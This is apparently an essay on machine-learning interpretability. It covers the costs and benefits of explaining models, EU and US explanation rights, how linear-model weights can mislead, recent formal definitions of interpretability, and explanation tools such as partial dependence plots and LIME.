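A hypothetical example shows when examining a model is worth the delay. Suppose a model would prevent five deaths a month across a group of hospitals, and experts need three months to examine it. Waiting would lead to 15 deaths that the model would have prevented. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would kill 200 patients before anyone noticed, and that the experts would certainly find it. The examination then prevents 0.1 × 200 = 20 deaths on average, so the hospitals should wait. If the chance of a fault is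 only 5%, the examination prevents 10 deaths on average, fewer than the 15 that result from the delay. Expected deaths are the same with or without the examination when the chance of a fault is 7.5%.

Nobody knows this probability for a new model, and experts do miss things, as the pneumonia researchers did with chest pain and lung disease. But a hospital rarely has to choose between a three-month examination and immediate use, because experts can examine the model while the hospital buys the system, trains staff and runs a trial.

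European lawmakers gave some official support to the claim about costs in July 2026, when they amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems and cited "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". But the lawmakers attributed the burden to late technical standards and to national authorities that did not yet exist. The requirements cover bias, robustness and security against attack as well as transparency. The postponement is evidence that the whole package was expensive to follow without guidance, but it does not show how much explanations added to the cost.

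### Trade secrets and gaming

A company may spend years developing a scoring model that a rival could copy in an afternoon once it is public. If developers cannot profit from readable models, fewer will build them.

However, secrecy protects simple models less than their owners might hope. A linear model with ten features has ten weights and an intercept, and a rival who obtains exact scores for eleven suitably different applications can solve for all of them without any explanations. A large neural network is much harder to reconstruct, so its owner loses less by explaining one refusal to an applicant.

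The argument about gaming is strongest for fraud. If a bank reveals that it investigates transfers above €10,000, criminals will send €9,900. The argument is weaker for credit, where the effect depends on which features the model uses. If an applicant learns that missed payments count against her and starts paying on time, she becomes a better risk, which is what the lender wanted. If the model instead gives higher scores to people with several phone contracts, she can sign up for more of them without becoming more likely to repay. Lenders have good reason to stop using a feature like that as well as to hide it.

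Eric Loomis's appeal against his sentence shows how secrecy can disadvantage the person being judged. The owner of COMPAS, the program that rated him as likely to reoffend, treated its workings as a trade secret. Loomis could see his scores and dispute the facts about himself, but he could not find out how much each fact had counted. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in 2016, reasoning that he could check the information that went into the score and that the sentencing judge had other grounds for the sentence. However, the court required future scores of this kind to come with a written warning to the judge that, among other things, the company has not disclosed how the program weighs its factors.

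The warning may make a judge more cautious, but it would not have helped Loomis find a mistake in the weighting. The risk of gaming is not a strong reason for the secrecy here either. A defendant cannot change his age or his past offences, and it would be a good thing if people committed fewer crimes to lower their scores. He could slant his answers to the interview questions that COMPAS also uses, but that is a reason to rely less on those answers. The company's commercial interest is a stronger reason for secrecy, but a court could protect it by letting an expert examine the program in confidence.

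### Molnar's reply and the experiments on medical AI

Molnar argued the opposite, that in his experience a lack of interpretability slows adoption. This is plausible, since a manager who has to defend a system to auditors may well prefer one she can explain. But Molnar's evidence was his conversations with practitioners, and people who seek out a specialist in interpretability probably care about it more than most. They may also end up buying something different from what they tell him they need. Lipton made the related complaint that few researchers who cite doctors' wishes have asked any doctors.

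Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) provide better evidence in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*. They studied why people are reluctant to use medical AI even though it often outperforms human providers. They ran five experiments with 2,699 participants in total and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

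The first experiment resembled Bonezzi's studies of judges, but was about how a doctor or an algorithm examines images of skin for signs of cancer. Participants again overestimated how well they understood the doctor. Two further experiments found that people believe they understand medical decisions better when a person makes them than when an algorithm does.

The last two experiments connected this belief with willingness to use the service. Some participants saw a simple diagram of how the doctor or the algorithm reaches a diagnosis. For the algorithm, it showed a photograph of a mole being compared with images of harmless and cancerous moles. Without the diagram, people were less willing to use the algorithm than the doctor, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale in the first of these experiments and 1.1 in the second. With it, the gap almost disappeared in the first and fell to about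 0.6 in the second. The diagram did not make people less willing to use the doctor.

Cadario and colleagues also tested the idea outside the laboratory, with Google advertisements for a real skin cancer detection app. One version stated only that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The other stated that it checks how similar they are to cancerous moles in shape, size and colour. Google displayed the advertisements 14,013 times. People clicked on the more informative version 6.4% of the time and on the other 3.3%.

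These results support Molnar's claim that people hold back from a system when they feel they do not understand it. But none of the participants read a model or saw why it had made a particular prediction. They received a sentence or a diagram about how the algorithm works in general, which a company could produce even for a black box. Neither would reveal whether the app had learned to recognise cancer or, say, the ruler that dermatologists often place beside a suspicious mole. If a general description is enough to raise uptake, a false but reassuring one might work just as well, and a company that only wants more customers has little reason to build a model anyone can follow.

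The advertisements have another weakness as evidence about understanding. "Shape, size and colour" is more concrete than "checks moles", and concrete advertisements may attract more clicks whatever they explain. Clicking also doesn't show that someone would use the app or trust its result. The participants were members of the public, but hospitals decide which systems to buy and doctors decide whether to follow them. Many researchers doubt that post hoc explanations help doctors make that decision well.

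### Opaque systems that are already in use

If opacity were a serious barrier to adoption, few black boxes should have reached hospitals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a list of authorised devices that use AI, which it updated on 4 September 2026 (*CDRH New*, 2026). The list now has 1,614 entries, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The true number may be higher, because the agency compiles the list by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, quotes the agency's caution that the list is "not a comprehensive resource".

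The growth is recent. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, which analysed an earlier version of the list with 1,247 devices, counted 10 authorisations in the ten years from 1995 and 253 in 2024. About 96% of the devices came through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This usually takes no new clinical trial, and the manufacturer does not have to make the model readable.

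The list gives each device's name, maker and medical field, but not whether people can understand its model. Many of the devices analyse scans, for which developers normally use neural networks, so a large number are probably opaque. This is good evidence that opacity does not keep a device off the American market. It is much weaker evidence against Molnar's claim about adoption, because the list does not show whether cleared devices are used, and some may go unused because radiologists do not trust them.

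Opacity has evidently not kept a large part of the world's population from using ChatGPT. By OpenAI's count, it had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, though nobody can follow how its neural network produces a given answer. Yet The Medical Futurist reports that, as of the same month, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI or a large language model. Opacity alone does not explain the difference, since the agency has cleared many other devices that are probably opaque. Generative systems are hard to test because their answers can vary almost without limit, and manufacturers may have submitted few devices that use them.

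Someone who asks ChatGPT to draft a letter has chosen to use it. She can read the draft, correct it, and use something else if the draft is bad. If it contains a mistake, she is usually the one harmed. Usefulness and price matter to her much more than an explanation of how the network produced the text.

When a bank uses a program to score borrowers, the bank chooses the program and benefits if it is accurate on average, even if a particular borrower's score is wrong. The borrower may not know that the program exists, and she cannot test it by trying again with different facts. Her dissatisfaction affects the bank only if she complains, sues or can easily borrow elsewhere. Whether the bank adopts a program therefore depends on cost, accuracy, staff and the law, and hardly at all on whether borrowers can understand it. COMPAS similarly spread through American courts without the consent of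 defendants like Loomis.

ChatGPT's popularity is strong evidence against any general claim that people refuse to use what they cannot understand, but it is little evidence about whether banks, courts or hospitals would adopt models faster if they were interpretable. Personal and institutional use also overlap. A recruiter who asks a chatbot to rank applicants has chosen the tool for her own convenience, but the applicants have not chosen it, and her employer may never have assessed it.

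### The law in late 2026

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on contract or consent must let the person have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. She is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

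The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), interpreted those words in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring firm, had rated her as a poor credit risk. When she asked for an explanation, the firm said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and supplied a score that suggested her credit was very good.

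An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had already met its obligation. CK sued again, and a second court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value given to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. That court asked the CJEU whether EU law required this disclosure.

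The judges held that CK has a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand. This differs from the kind of explanation the expert had in mind. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The program's complexity does not excuse giving no explanation. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

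A lender can meet this standard and keep its black box by rerunning the program on altered versions of the application. The requirement to explain what was "actually applied" is harder to meet, because it rules out plausible but false explanations. If the Austrian court confirms that the real assessment differed from the one CK received, the firm must explain the difference.

The firm had argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more, and Austrian law generally denied access in such cases. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. This answers much of the objection about trade secrets, because a rival need never see the model. A similar procedure would have let a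 court in Wisconsin examine COMPAS on Loomis's behalf. The procedure depends on officials who can examine a model, and CK would have to trust their judgment about whatever they withheld.

The duty also reaches companies that only supply scores. Mondaq's *How Much Information Needs To Be Provided To Data Subjects* explains that under the CJEU's 2023 SCHUFA judgment, a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. Stibbe's *CJEU confirms "right of explanation"*, a law firm's commentary, predicts a significant impact on organisations that use such systems, though its lawyers advise those organisations. CK's case suggests that the pressure may build slowly, because more than five years passed between the first Austrian ruling and the CJEU's answer, and the dispute then had to return to the court in Vienna.

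The AI Act adds a second right, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*. A person significantly affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, this right applies even if a human made the final decision. But a bank might comply by stating that the score was one of three factors, while saying little about how the program calculated it.

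An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right to explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act may have limited practical effect because it overlaps with the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses that the Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center wrote for an Austrian ministry, notes that Article 86 gives no detailed instructions for complying. Vague duties can deter cautious companies more than strict duties do, because a company cannot tell when it has done enough.

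The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the requirements for high-risk systems in listed uses, which include credit scoring and recruitment, have moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they have moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones only certain sections of the Act. The right to an explanation is in a different section, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that define which systems are high-risk are in a postponed section, so companies can argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027.

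The European Union exempted high-risk systems put on the market before the new dates unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that installs a scoring program in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design may never have to meet the new requirements.

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. According to WBK's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants a written statement of reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to be specific and to give the principal reasons. The CFPB withdrew its circular on complex algorithms in May 2025. The duty remains because the circular only interpreted the Act, but lenders may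 now expect less trouble if their reasons are vague.

Credit is the best available test of whether a duty to explain keeps automated systems off the market. The duty evidently has not done so, since automated credit scores became routine in the United States while it was in force, though it may have affected which models lenders chose. CU Times' *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning* (2022) quotes Elizabeth Sullivan of CUNA, a trade association for credit unions, who expected the CFPB's circular to have minimal impact because credit unions were already committed to complying with the rules. She also said that few relied exclusively on such algorithms. Credit unions may have had no use for complex models, or the duty may already have discouraged them from using such models, in which case her second remark supports the objection.

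### Comparing deployment with and without a duty

To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to compare organisations that have to explain their systems with similar ones that do not. The most direct method would be an experiment in which a company offers the same diagnostic model to forty hospitals and randomly chooses twenty that must give each patient an explanation of its output. Researchers would then record how many hospitals in each group started to use the model, how long they took, how often doctors followed its advice, and what happened to the patients. If the hospitals that had to give explanations took six months longer to start using the model, but their doctors followed its correct advice more often, both Molnar and his opponents would be partly right.

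Governments can rarely randomise a law, but the AI Act's staggered dates give researchers another way to estimate its effect. The requirements apply to credit and recruitment systems from December 2027 and to regulated products eight months later. Researchers could count new systems in each field before and after December 2027, and do the same in countries without such requirements. If launches of new credit models fell by 20% in the EU and by 5% elsewhere, the 15-point difference would be a rough estimate of the law's effect, provided that launches in both markets would otherwise have changed by the same percentage.

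The estimate would cover all the high-risk requirements together, so researchers would still have to ask companies which ones had delayed or ended a project. The exemption for existing systems is another difficulty because it gives companies a reason to install new models just before the deadline. Launches would jump in the autumn of 2027 and drop in the new year, even if the law had no lasting effect on how many systems banks use. Researchers would need to start counting well before that autumn.

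## The objection that linear models are not interpretable either

FICO, the American credit-scoring company, has trained its credit models with logistic regression and cited interpretability as a reason. Lipton mentions this in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, where he questions the underlying assumption that people can understand linear models but not neural networks. If linear models, the standard example of interpretable models, are also hard to understand, a hospital might reasonably ask what it would gain by replacing its neural network with one.

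Lipton concludes only that linear models are not "strictly more interpretable" than deep networks, because the answer depends on what "interpretable" means. People who raise the objection go further and question the whole distinction between readable models and black boxes.

Besides the plain linear model, the dispute covers logistic regression, which predicts the probability p of a yes-or-no outcome, such as default. It uses the linear model's weighted sum for the logarithm of the odds:

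ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 0.8, for example, gives odds of 4 to 1.

### Three senses of transparency

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take a case and the model's weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A lender's linear model with two features passes easily. If it had 10,000 features, a single prediction would take about 14 hours at five seconds per step. A neural network with three inputs, two units in its middle layer and one output has eight weights and three biases, so someone with a calculator could finish in a few minutes. By this test, the small network is more transparent than the large linear model. Decision trees complicate the test, because a tree twelve questions deep can have 4,096 leaves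 but needs only twelve questions for any one prediction.

Decomposability, another of Lipton's terms, means that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Linear models often lose this property when developers try to match the accuracy of networks by designing complicated features, such as a mixture of forty laboratory results, whose weight no doctor could interpret. Lipton cites his own work on hospital records, in which linear models came close to a neural network's accuracy only with such features. Networks usually work from raw or lightly processed data, so their inputs are familiar, although the units in their middle layers may not be.

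Linear models do better on algorithmic transparency, which is how well people understand the learning procedure. Training a linear model provably reaches a unique solution (as long as no feature duplicates others), whereas nobody can guarantee in advance that training a deep network will work on a new problem. But Lipton says in an earlier KDnuggets post, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, that people outside machine learning usually want to understand the model, not the algorithm that produced it.

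The comparison is lopsided because it sets a huge linear model against a tiny network. The networks that hospitals and banks would want to use have thousands or millions of weights, while Rudin recommends models with few features. Lipton's argument shows that linearity alone does not make a model interpretable, since the model's size and the meaning of its features also matter. But it does not show that a linear model with five familiar features is as hard to understand as an ordinary network.

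### How the weights of a small model can mislead

Even when a linear model is small, people can draw false conclusions from its weights. Suppose a nurse weighs babies wrapped in blankets. Let z be a baby's weight and d the weight of its blanket, and suppose the two are independent, so that heavy babies do not tend to get heavy blankets. The model has two features, the reading on the scale and the weight of the blanket:

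x₁ = z + d

x₂ = d

The perfect predictor of the baby's weight is x₁ − x₂, which gives the features coefficients of 1 and −1. Anyone who ranks features by the size of their coefficients will conclude that the blanket matters as much as the scale. Yet the blanket's weight is unrelated to the baby's and would be useless as a predictor on its own.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) applies the same algebra to brain recordings. One sensor picks up the brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the other only the heartbeat. A further example simulates two sensors in two experimental conditions, and only the first sensor responds to the difference between the conditions. Its correlation with the condition is 0.83, and the second sensor's is 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92 by giving the second sensor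 twice the weight of the first, because the second helps cancel noise. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

Statisticians call a feature like the blanket a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the outcome, but it improves predictions by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model has to correct for age. If normal pressure were 100 plus half the patient's age, the model would subtract half a point for every year. A doctor might read the negative weight as evidence that ageing protects against the disease.

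*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) points out that using fewer features does not solve the problem, because the most accurate small model may need the suppressor. GAMs can mislead in the same way. Haufe and colleagues say that suppressors are common in real data, but their proofs rely on constructed examples, which show that the problem can occur, not how often it does.

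Nearly identical features cause a different problem. Suppose a lender has two records of each applicant's monthly income, one from her employer and one from her tax return, and that the correct score adds 3 points for each thousand. The training data cannot easily distinguish between these three models:

| Weight on employer's figure | Weight on tax figure | Score if both figures are 4.0 | Score if they are 4.0 and 4.1 | Score if they are 4.0 and 2.0 |
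|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 12 | 12.15 | 9 |
| 10 | −7 | 12 | 11.3 | 26 |

Someone who saw only the last model would think that declaring more income to the tax office makes a person a worse risk. The models give almost the same scores when the two figures agree, but very different scores to an applicant whose figures are far apart. Weights can mislead in this way even when features are not duplicates. In Lipton's blog post, a model that predicts diabetes might give sugar intake little or even negative weight because it also has the patient's blood glucose, a much better predictor. Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, mention high correlations between measurements as one reason why linear brain maps are hard to interpret.

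Logistic regression adds a difficulty of its own, because its weights apply to the logarithm of the odds. If a missed payment has a weight of 0.7, each one multiplies the odds of default by e^0.7, or about 2. How much this changes the probability depends on where the borrower started:

| Probability before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
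| 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 38 | 0.97 |

The same weight raises the probability by 17 percentage points for one borrower and by about 2 for another. A loan officer who remembers that a missed payment "doubles the risk" will be roughly right about the safest borrowers but will badly overestimate the risk for the others.

Weights also depend on the units of measurement. Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023), in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, imagine a cancer model that multiplies a tumour's size in square millimetres by 0.3 and its percentage growth by 0.5, so growth appears to matter more. If the clinic measures size in square centimetres instead, its weight becomes 30 and size appears to matter far more, although the predictions stay the same.

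### Molnar's reply

Molnar answers that the weights of a linear model have a correct interpretation, which people can learn. If one feature increases by one unit and the other features in the model stay the same, the prediction changes by the weight. In logistic regression, the same increase multiplies the odds by e raised to the weight. He adds that linearity still makes a model much easier to follow than a network.

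This interpretation removes the errors about units and odds. A weight of 0.3 means 0.3 points per square millimetre, which is the same as 30 points per square centimetre. To compare the importance of two features, a doctor can multiply each weight by how much the feature typically varies between patients. If tumour size typically varies by 20 square millimetres and growth by 10 percentage points, size accounts for about 6 points and growth for about 5. This comparison doesn't depend on the units, though it does depend on which patients she has in mind.

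Huber and colleagues also object that a weighted sum of quantities as different as size, shape and growth has no physical meaning, and compare it to adding apples and oranges. But a grocer adds apples and oranges by multiplying the number of each by its price, which gives a total in money. Each weight in the cancer model similarly converts a measurement into points. A better version of their objection is that nobody has explained why ten points should mean cancer, and doctors can reasonably ask for that explanation before they operate.

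With the two records of income, Molnar's interpretation is correct but not very useful, because it describes what happens when an applicant's tax figure rises and her employer's figure does not, which hardly ever occurs in the data. The lender would learn more by adding the two weights, which come to 3 in every version, but she first has to notice that the features move together. Developers can also add a penalty for large weights during training. A penalty on the squares of the weights favours the even split, since 1.5² + 1.5² is smaller than 3² or 10² + 7². A penalty on their absolute sizes rules out the weights of 10 and −7 but cannot choose between the other two models. Huber and colleagues note that such penalties rest on assumptions that are hard to justify, and that a penalty can discard the cause and keep its effect. Neither penalty can show which record of income matters, because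 the data do not contain that information.

In the blanket example, Molnar's interpretation is true and sensible: of two babies with the same reading on the scale, the one in the heavier blanket is lighter. It also explains the negative weight on age. If two patients both have a blood pressure of 140 and normal pressure is 100 plus half of age, the 40-year-old is 20 points above normal and the 80-year-old is exactly normal. The younger patient is at greater risk, so the negative weight doesn't imply that ageing protects people. However, the weights don't show whether blankets or age are related to the outcome in the world.

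For that question, Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2013 to replace each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. For the babies this gives:

Cov(x₁, x₁ − x₂) = Var(z)

Cov(x₂, x₁ − x₂) = 0

The blanket now gets zero, and *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) confirms this result for a suppressor in a related classification problem. Brain researchers use the method too. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* (2026) applies it because the raw weights "cannot be directly interpreted". *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) addresses the same problem for non-linear models.

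But covariances can mislead people who want to understand the model. A baby's length is related to its weight, so length would have a large covariance with the prediction even though the model ignores it. Covariances are useful to a researcher who wants to know what is related to babies' weights, but a nurse who wants to know what the model uses should look at the model's weights instead.

The difference matters when people act on a model. If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, a regulator may suspect discrimination. Haufe and colleagues point out that the model could instead be using sex to correct another feature, such as a test score that differs between men and women for reasons unrelated to the job. The regulator cannot tell from the weight alone whether the model is discriminating or making this kind of correction.

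A weight can even change sign when developers add a feature. Lipton's example is flu vaccination, and some invented numbers show how this works:

| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Old people who caught flu | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Young people who caught flu | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Everyone who caught flu | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) |

A model without age would give vaccination a positive weight, as if it caused flu, because old people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch flu. Adding age makes the weight negative. Both weights are correct on Molnar's interpretation, since "the other features" are different in each model. Someone who wants to know whether vaccines work has to know which features belong in the model, and she can't learn that from the weights.

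The mistakes people still make after learning Molnar's interpretation are therefore mostly about the world. These mistakes are a serious problem for scientists who use linear models to make discoveries. But they are weak evidence that linear models are as opaque as networks, because networks have the same problem. Haufe and colleagues made this point about nonlinear models in 2013.

Molnar's claim that linear models are easier to follow holds up well. Suppose a model has ten yes-or-no features. In a linear model, each feature has the same effect for everybody, so a person has ten numbers to learn. In a network, the effect of a feature can depend on the other nine, which have 512 possible combinations, so the ten features could have as many as 5,120 different effects. Explanations of networks are usually local for this reason. Lipton warns that changing a single pixel may greatly alter a map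 of which pixels matter to an image network.

Linearity helps answer narrow questions even when a model has 10,000 features. A borrower who asks how one fewer missed payment would have changed her score needs only one weight. Linearity doesn't help if she asks why her score is 50 and 5,000 features contributed 0.01 points each, because any five contributions would explain only a thousandth of the score. Molnar's reply also assumes that people learn the correct interpretation, but in experiments people have misread even simple models.

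### Defining "interpretable" for a user and a task

Lipton also concludes from his comparison that researchers who call a model interpretable without saying what they mean make a claim that nobody can test, and he suggests that such claims may have a "quasi-scientific character". If the word has no fixed meaning, critics might conclude that the field has no subject. Krishnan's view that people can achieve the aims behind interpretability by other means would then be a reason to drop the word.

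Lipton's own, milder remedy is to ask researchers to choose a definition of interpretability and show that their model satisfies it. "Readable" has no single meaning either, since a physicist can read textbooks that a child can't, but a teacher can still find out whether her class can read a particular book.

Two papers from 2026 try to turn this idea into mathematics. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, propose that a model is interpretable for a particular user if it meets four conditions:

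1. The user can correctly predict the model's outputs.
2. The model keeps only the information it needs for the task.
3. The model's concepts mean the same as the user's, so that "red" in the model is what the user calls red.
4. The model belongs to a class of models that the user can reason about.

They call these conditions symmetries because each requires something to stay the same under a change. The first requires the user to get the same answer whether she translates a case into her own terms and predicts the outcome herself, or runs the model and translates its output. Nobody could check this for every input, since there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels. The condition about information makes the check manageable by reducing the image to a few relevant facts.

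One example of a user's limits is a model that predicts "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. A student who can think only in weighted sums cannot represent it. In any weighted sum, the scores for "only the first on" and "only the second on" add up to the same total as the scores for "both on" and "both off". The model needs high scores for the first pair and low scores for the second, so the two totals would have to differ. A researcher who can also think about a correction that applies only when both inputs are on can represent the model, so it is interpretable for her but not for the student. If interpretability depends on the user in this way, linearity has no special status. It helps users who think in linear terms, but an additive model of individual pixels is still not interpretable, because people don't use pixels as concepts.

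Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, start from a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. They require that the model and the user agree on what the concepts mean, that the output depends only on those concepts, and that the user can handle the way the model combines them. A rule with a thousand conditions fails the last requirement even if each condition is clear. They define classes of models by what leaves them unchanged. A function f of a concept c is linear, for example, if averaging its values at equal distances on either side of any point gives its value at that point:

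f(c) = ½ (f(c + δ) + f(c − δ))

The function c² fails this test. At c = 3 with δ = 1, the average is (16 + 4) / 2 = 10, while the function's value is 9.

These definitions answer the charge that nobody can say what "interpretable" means. Lipton's large linear model does not meet them, because its engineered features are not concepts the user shares and there are far too many of them. However, both papers take the user's abilities as given. Applying the definitions to a loan officer, for example, requires experiments to find out which concepts she shares with the model and how complicated a combination of them she can handle. The two papers share several authors but list different conditions, which suggests that the definition is still changing.

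In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues argue that developers should first ask what people need to know, then define what a correct answer would be, and only then design a method. A regulator may want to know whether sex unduly affects hiring decisions, a doctor whether a prediction relies on biologically irrelevant features, and a developer which features she can delete. Haufe and colleagues doubt that one explanation can serve all three. As a minimum requirement for many of these purposes, they propose that a method should mark a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the outcome.

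The model for weighing babies shows why a definition of interpretability must specify both a user and a task. A nurse who wants to check a prediction can interpret the model because she knows what a scale and a blanket are and can subtract, so it meets the conditions in both of Barbiero's papers. But the model would mislead a nurse who wants to learn about babies if she read its coefficients as a list of what is related to a baby's weight. That reading violates the requirement of Haufe and colleagues.

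Anyone who accepts this answer has to give up the general claim that linear models are interpretable. Haufe and colleagues think the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is misleading, because even simple models are ambiguous until people know how the data arose. They concede that a model with few features leaves fewer to investigate. This is a considerable advantage for a bank that has to check each one.

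### Why linear models can still work

Linear models may have another advantage that does not depend on whether anyone understands them. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) argues that a linear model can predict better than a flexible one in a new place, because the flexible model can learn complicated patterns that hold only where its training data came from. For example, doctors at one hospital might order two tests together only when they suspect a dangerous infection, so the combination is a warning sign there, but it may be routine at another hospital.

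Their main result compares two ideal models that developers train at one hospital and use at another. Suppose the best possible prediction at each hospital consists of a linear part, which is the same at both, and a nonlinear part, which may differ. The linear model learns only the shared part. The flexible model also learns the nonlinear part from the first hospital. In the simplest case, the nonlinear part at the second hospital is a times as large as at the first. If G is the average square of the nonlinear part at the first hospital, each model's avoidable squared error at the second is:

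linear model: a²G

flexible model: (1 − a)²G

The linear model is better whenever a is less than ½. If G is 100 and a is 0.3, the linear model's error is 9 and the flexible model's is 49. If a is 0.8, the errors are 64 and 4, so the hospital should use the flexible model.

With limited data, each model also makes some error in estimating its patterns. If this error is larger by V for the flexible model, then under some further assumptions the threshold rises from ½ to ½ + V / (2G). With V at 20 and G at 100, the linear model would be better for any a below 0.6.

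The result assumes that patients at the two hospitals have the same mix of features and that the loss is squared error. Lin and colleagues say that the threshold of ½ is specific to this setting. They report no experiments of their own, but cite a review of clinical prediction studies in which machine learning did not consistently outperform logistic regression. They also recommend testing models on data from whole hospitals or periods left out of training. Models between the two extremes, such as GAMs, could keep the curves that pass such a test.

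A linear model can still learn an unreliable pattern if that pattern is linear, as when logistic regression gave asthma a negative weight in the pneumonia records.

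## Whether explanations of a black box are true to the model

A doctor can read a logistic regression and find a negative weight on asthma, but a neural network has no such weight. Molnar proposed building whichever model predicts best and using a separate tool to find out what it has learned. His replies to the objections about performance and adoption both depend on these tools. If a tool describes the network wrongly, a hospital could use it to examine the network, find nothing odd, and still send asthma patients home.

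### Partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To draw one for age in a network that predicts deaths from pneumonia, a developer would:

1. Take a sample of real patients and set everyone's age to 20, leaving their other features as they are.
2. Run the network on all of them and average the predictions.
3. Do the same for 30, 40 and so on, and join the averages into a curve.

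If f is the model, v is the chosen age and rᵢ stands for the other features of patient i, the height of the curve at v is:

PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, rᵢ)

Explanation methods that only need to run the model work on any model, but those that average over cases can hide opposite effects. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, generated artificial data in which raising one feature by a unit lowers the outcome by 6 for half of the cases and raises it by 6 for the other half, depending on a second feature. The plot of the average prediction against the first feature was almost flat, as if that feature did not matter. They recommend also drawing a separate curve for each case, which makes the two groups visible.

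The method also produces unrealistic patients. If some people in the sample live in nursing homes, setting every age to 20 creates 20-year-old nursing home residents. The training data included few or no such patients, so the network's predictions for them may be arbitrary, but the average gives these predictions the same weight as those for ordinary patients. Molnar and colleagues call this problem extrapolation. Other methods that change one feature at a time also have it.

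### LIME

LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour around that case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of a case x as the simple model g that minimises:

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The usual version measures the imitation error as:

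L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Each z is an altered copy of the case, z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which parts of the original the copy keeps, and πₓ(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. To explain why a program rated a book review as positive, LIME makes thousands of copies of the review, deleting random words from each, and records the program's prediction for every copy. It then selects a few words, say ten, and fits a linear model that predicts the program's output from their presence or absence. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

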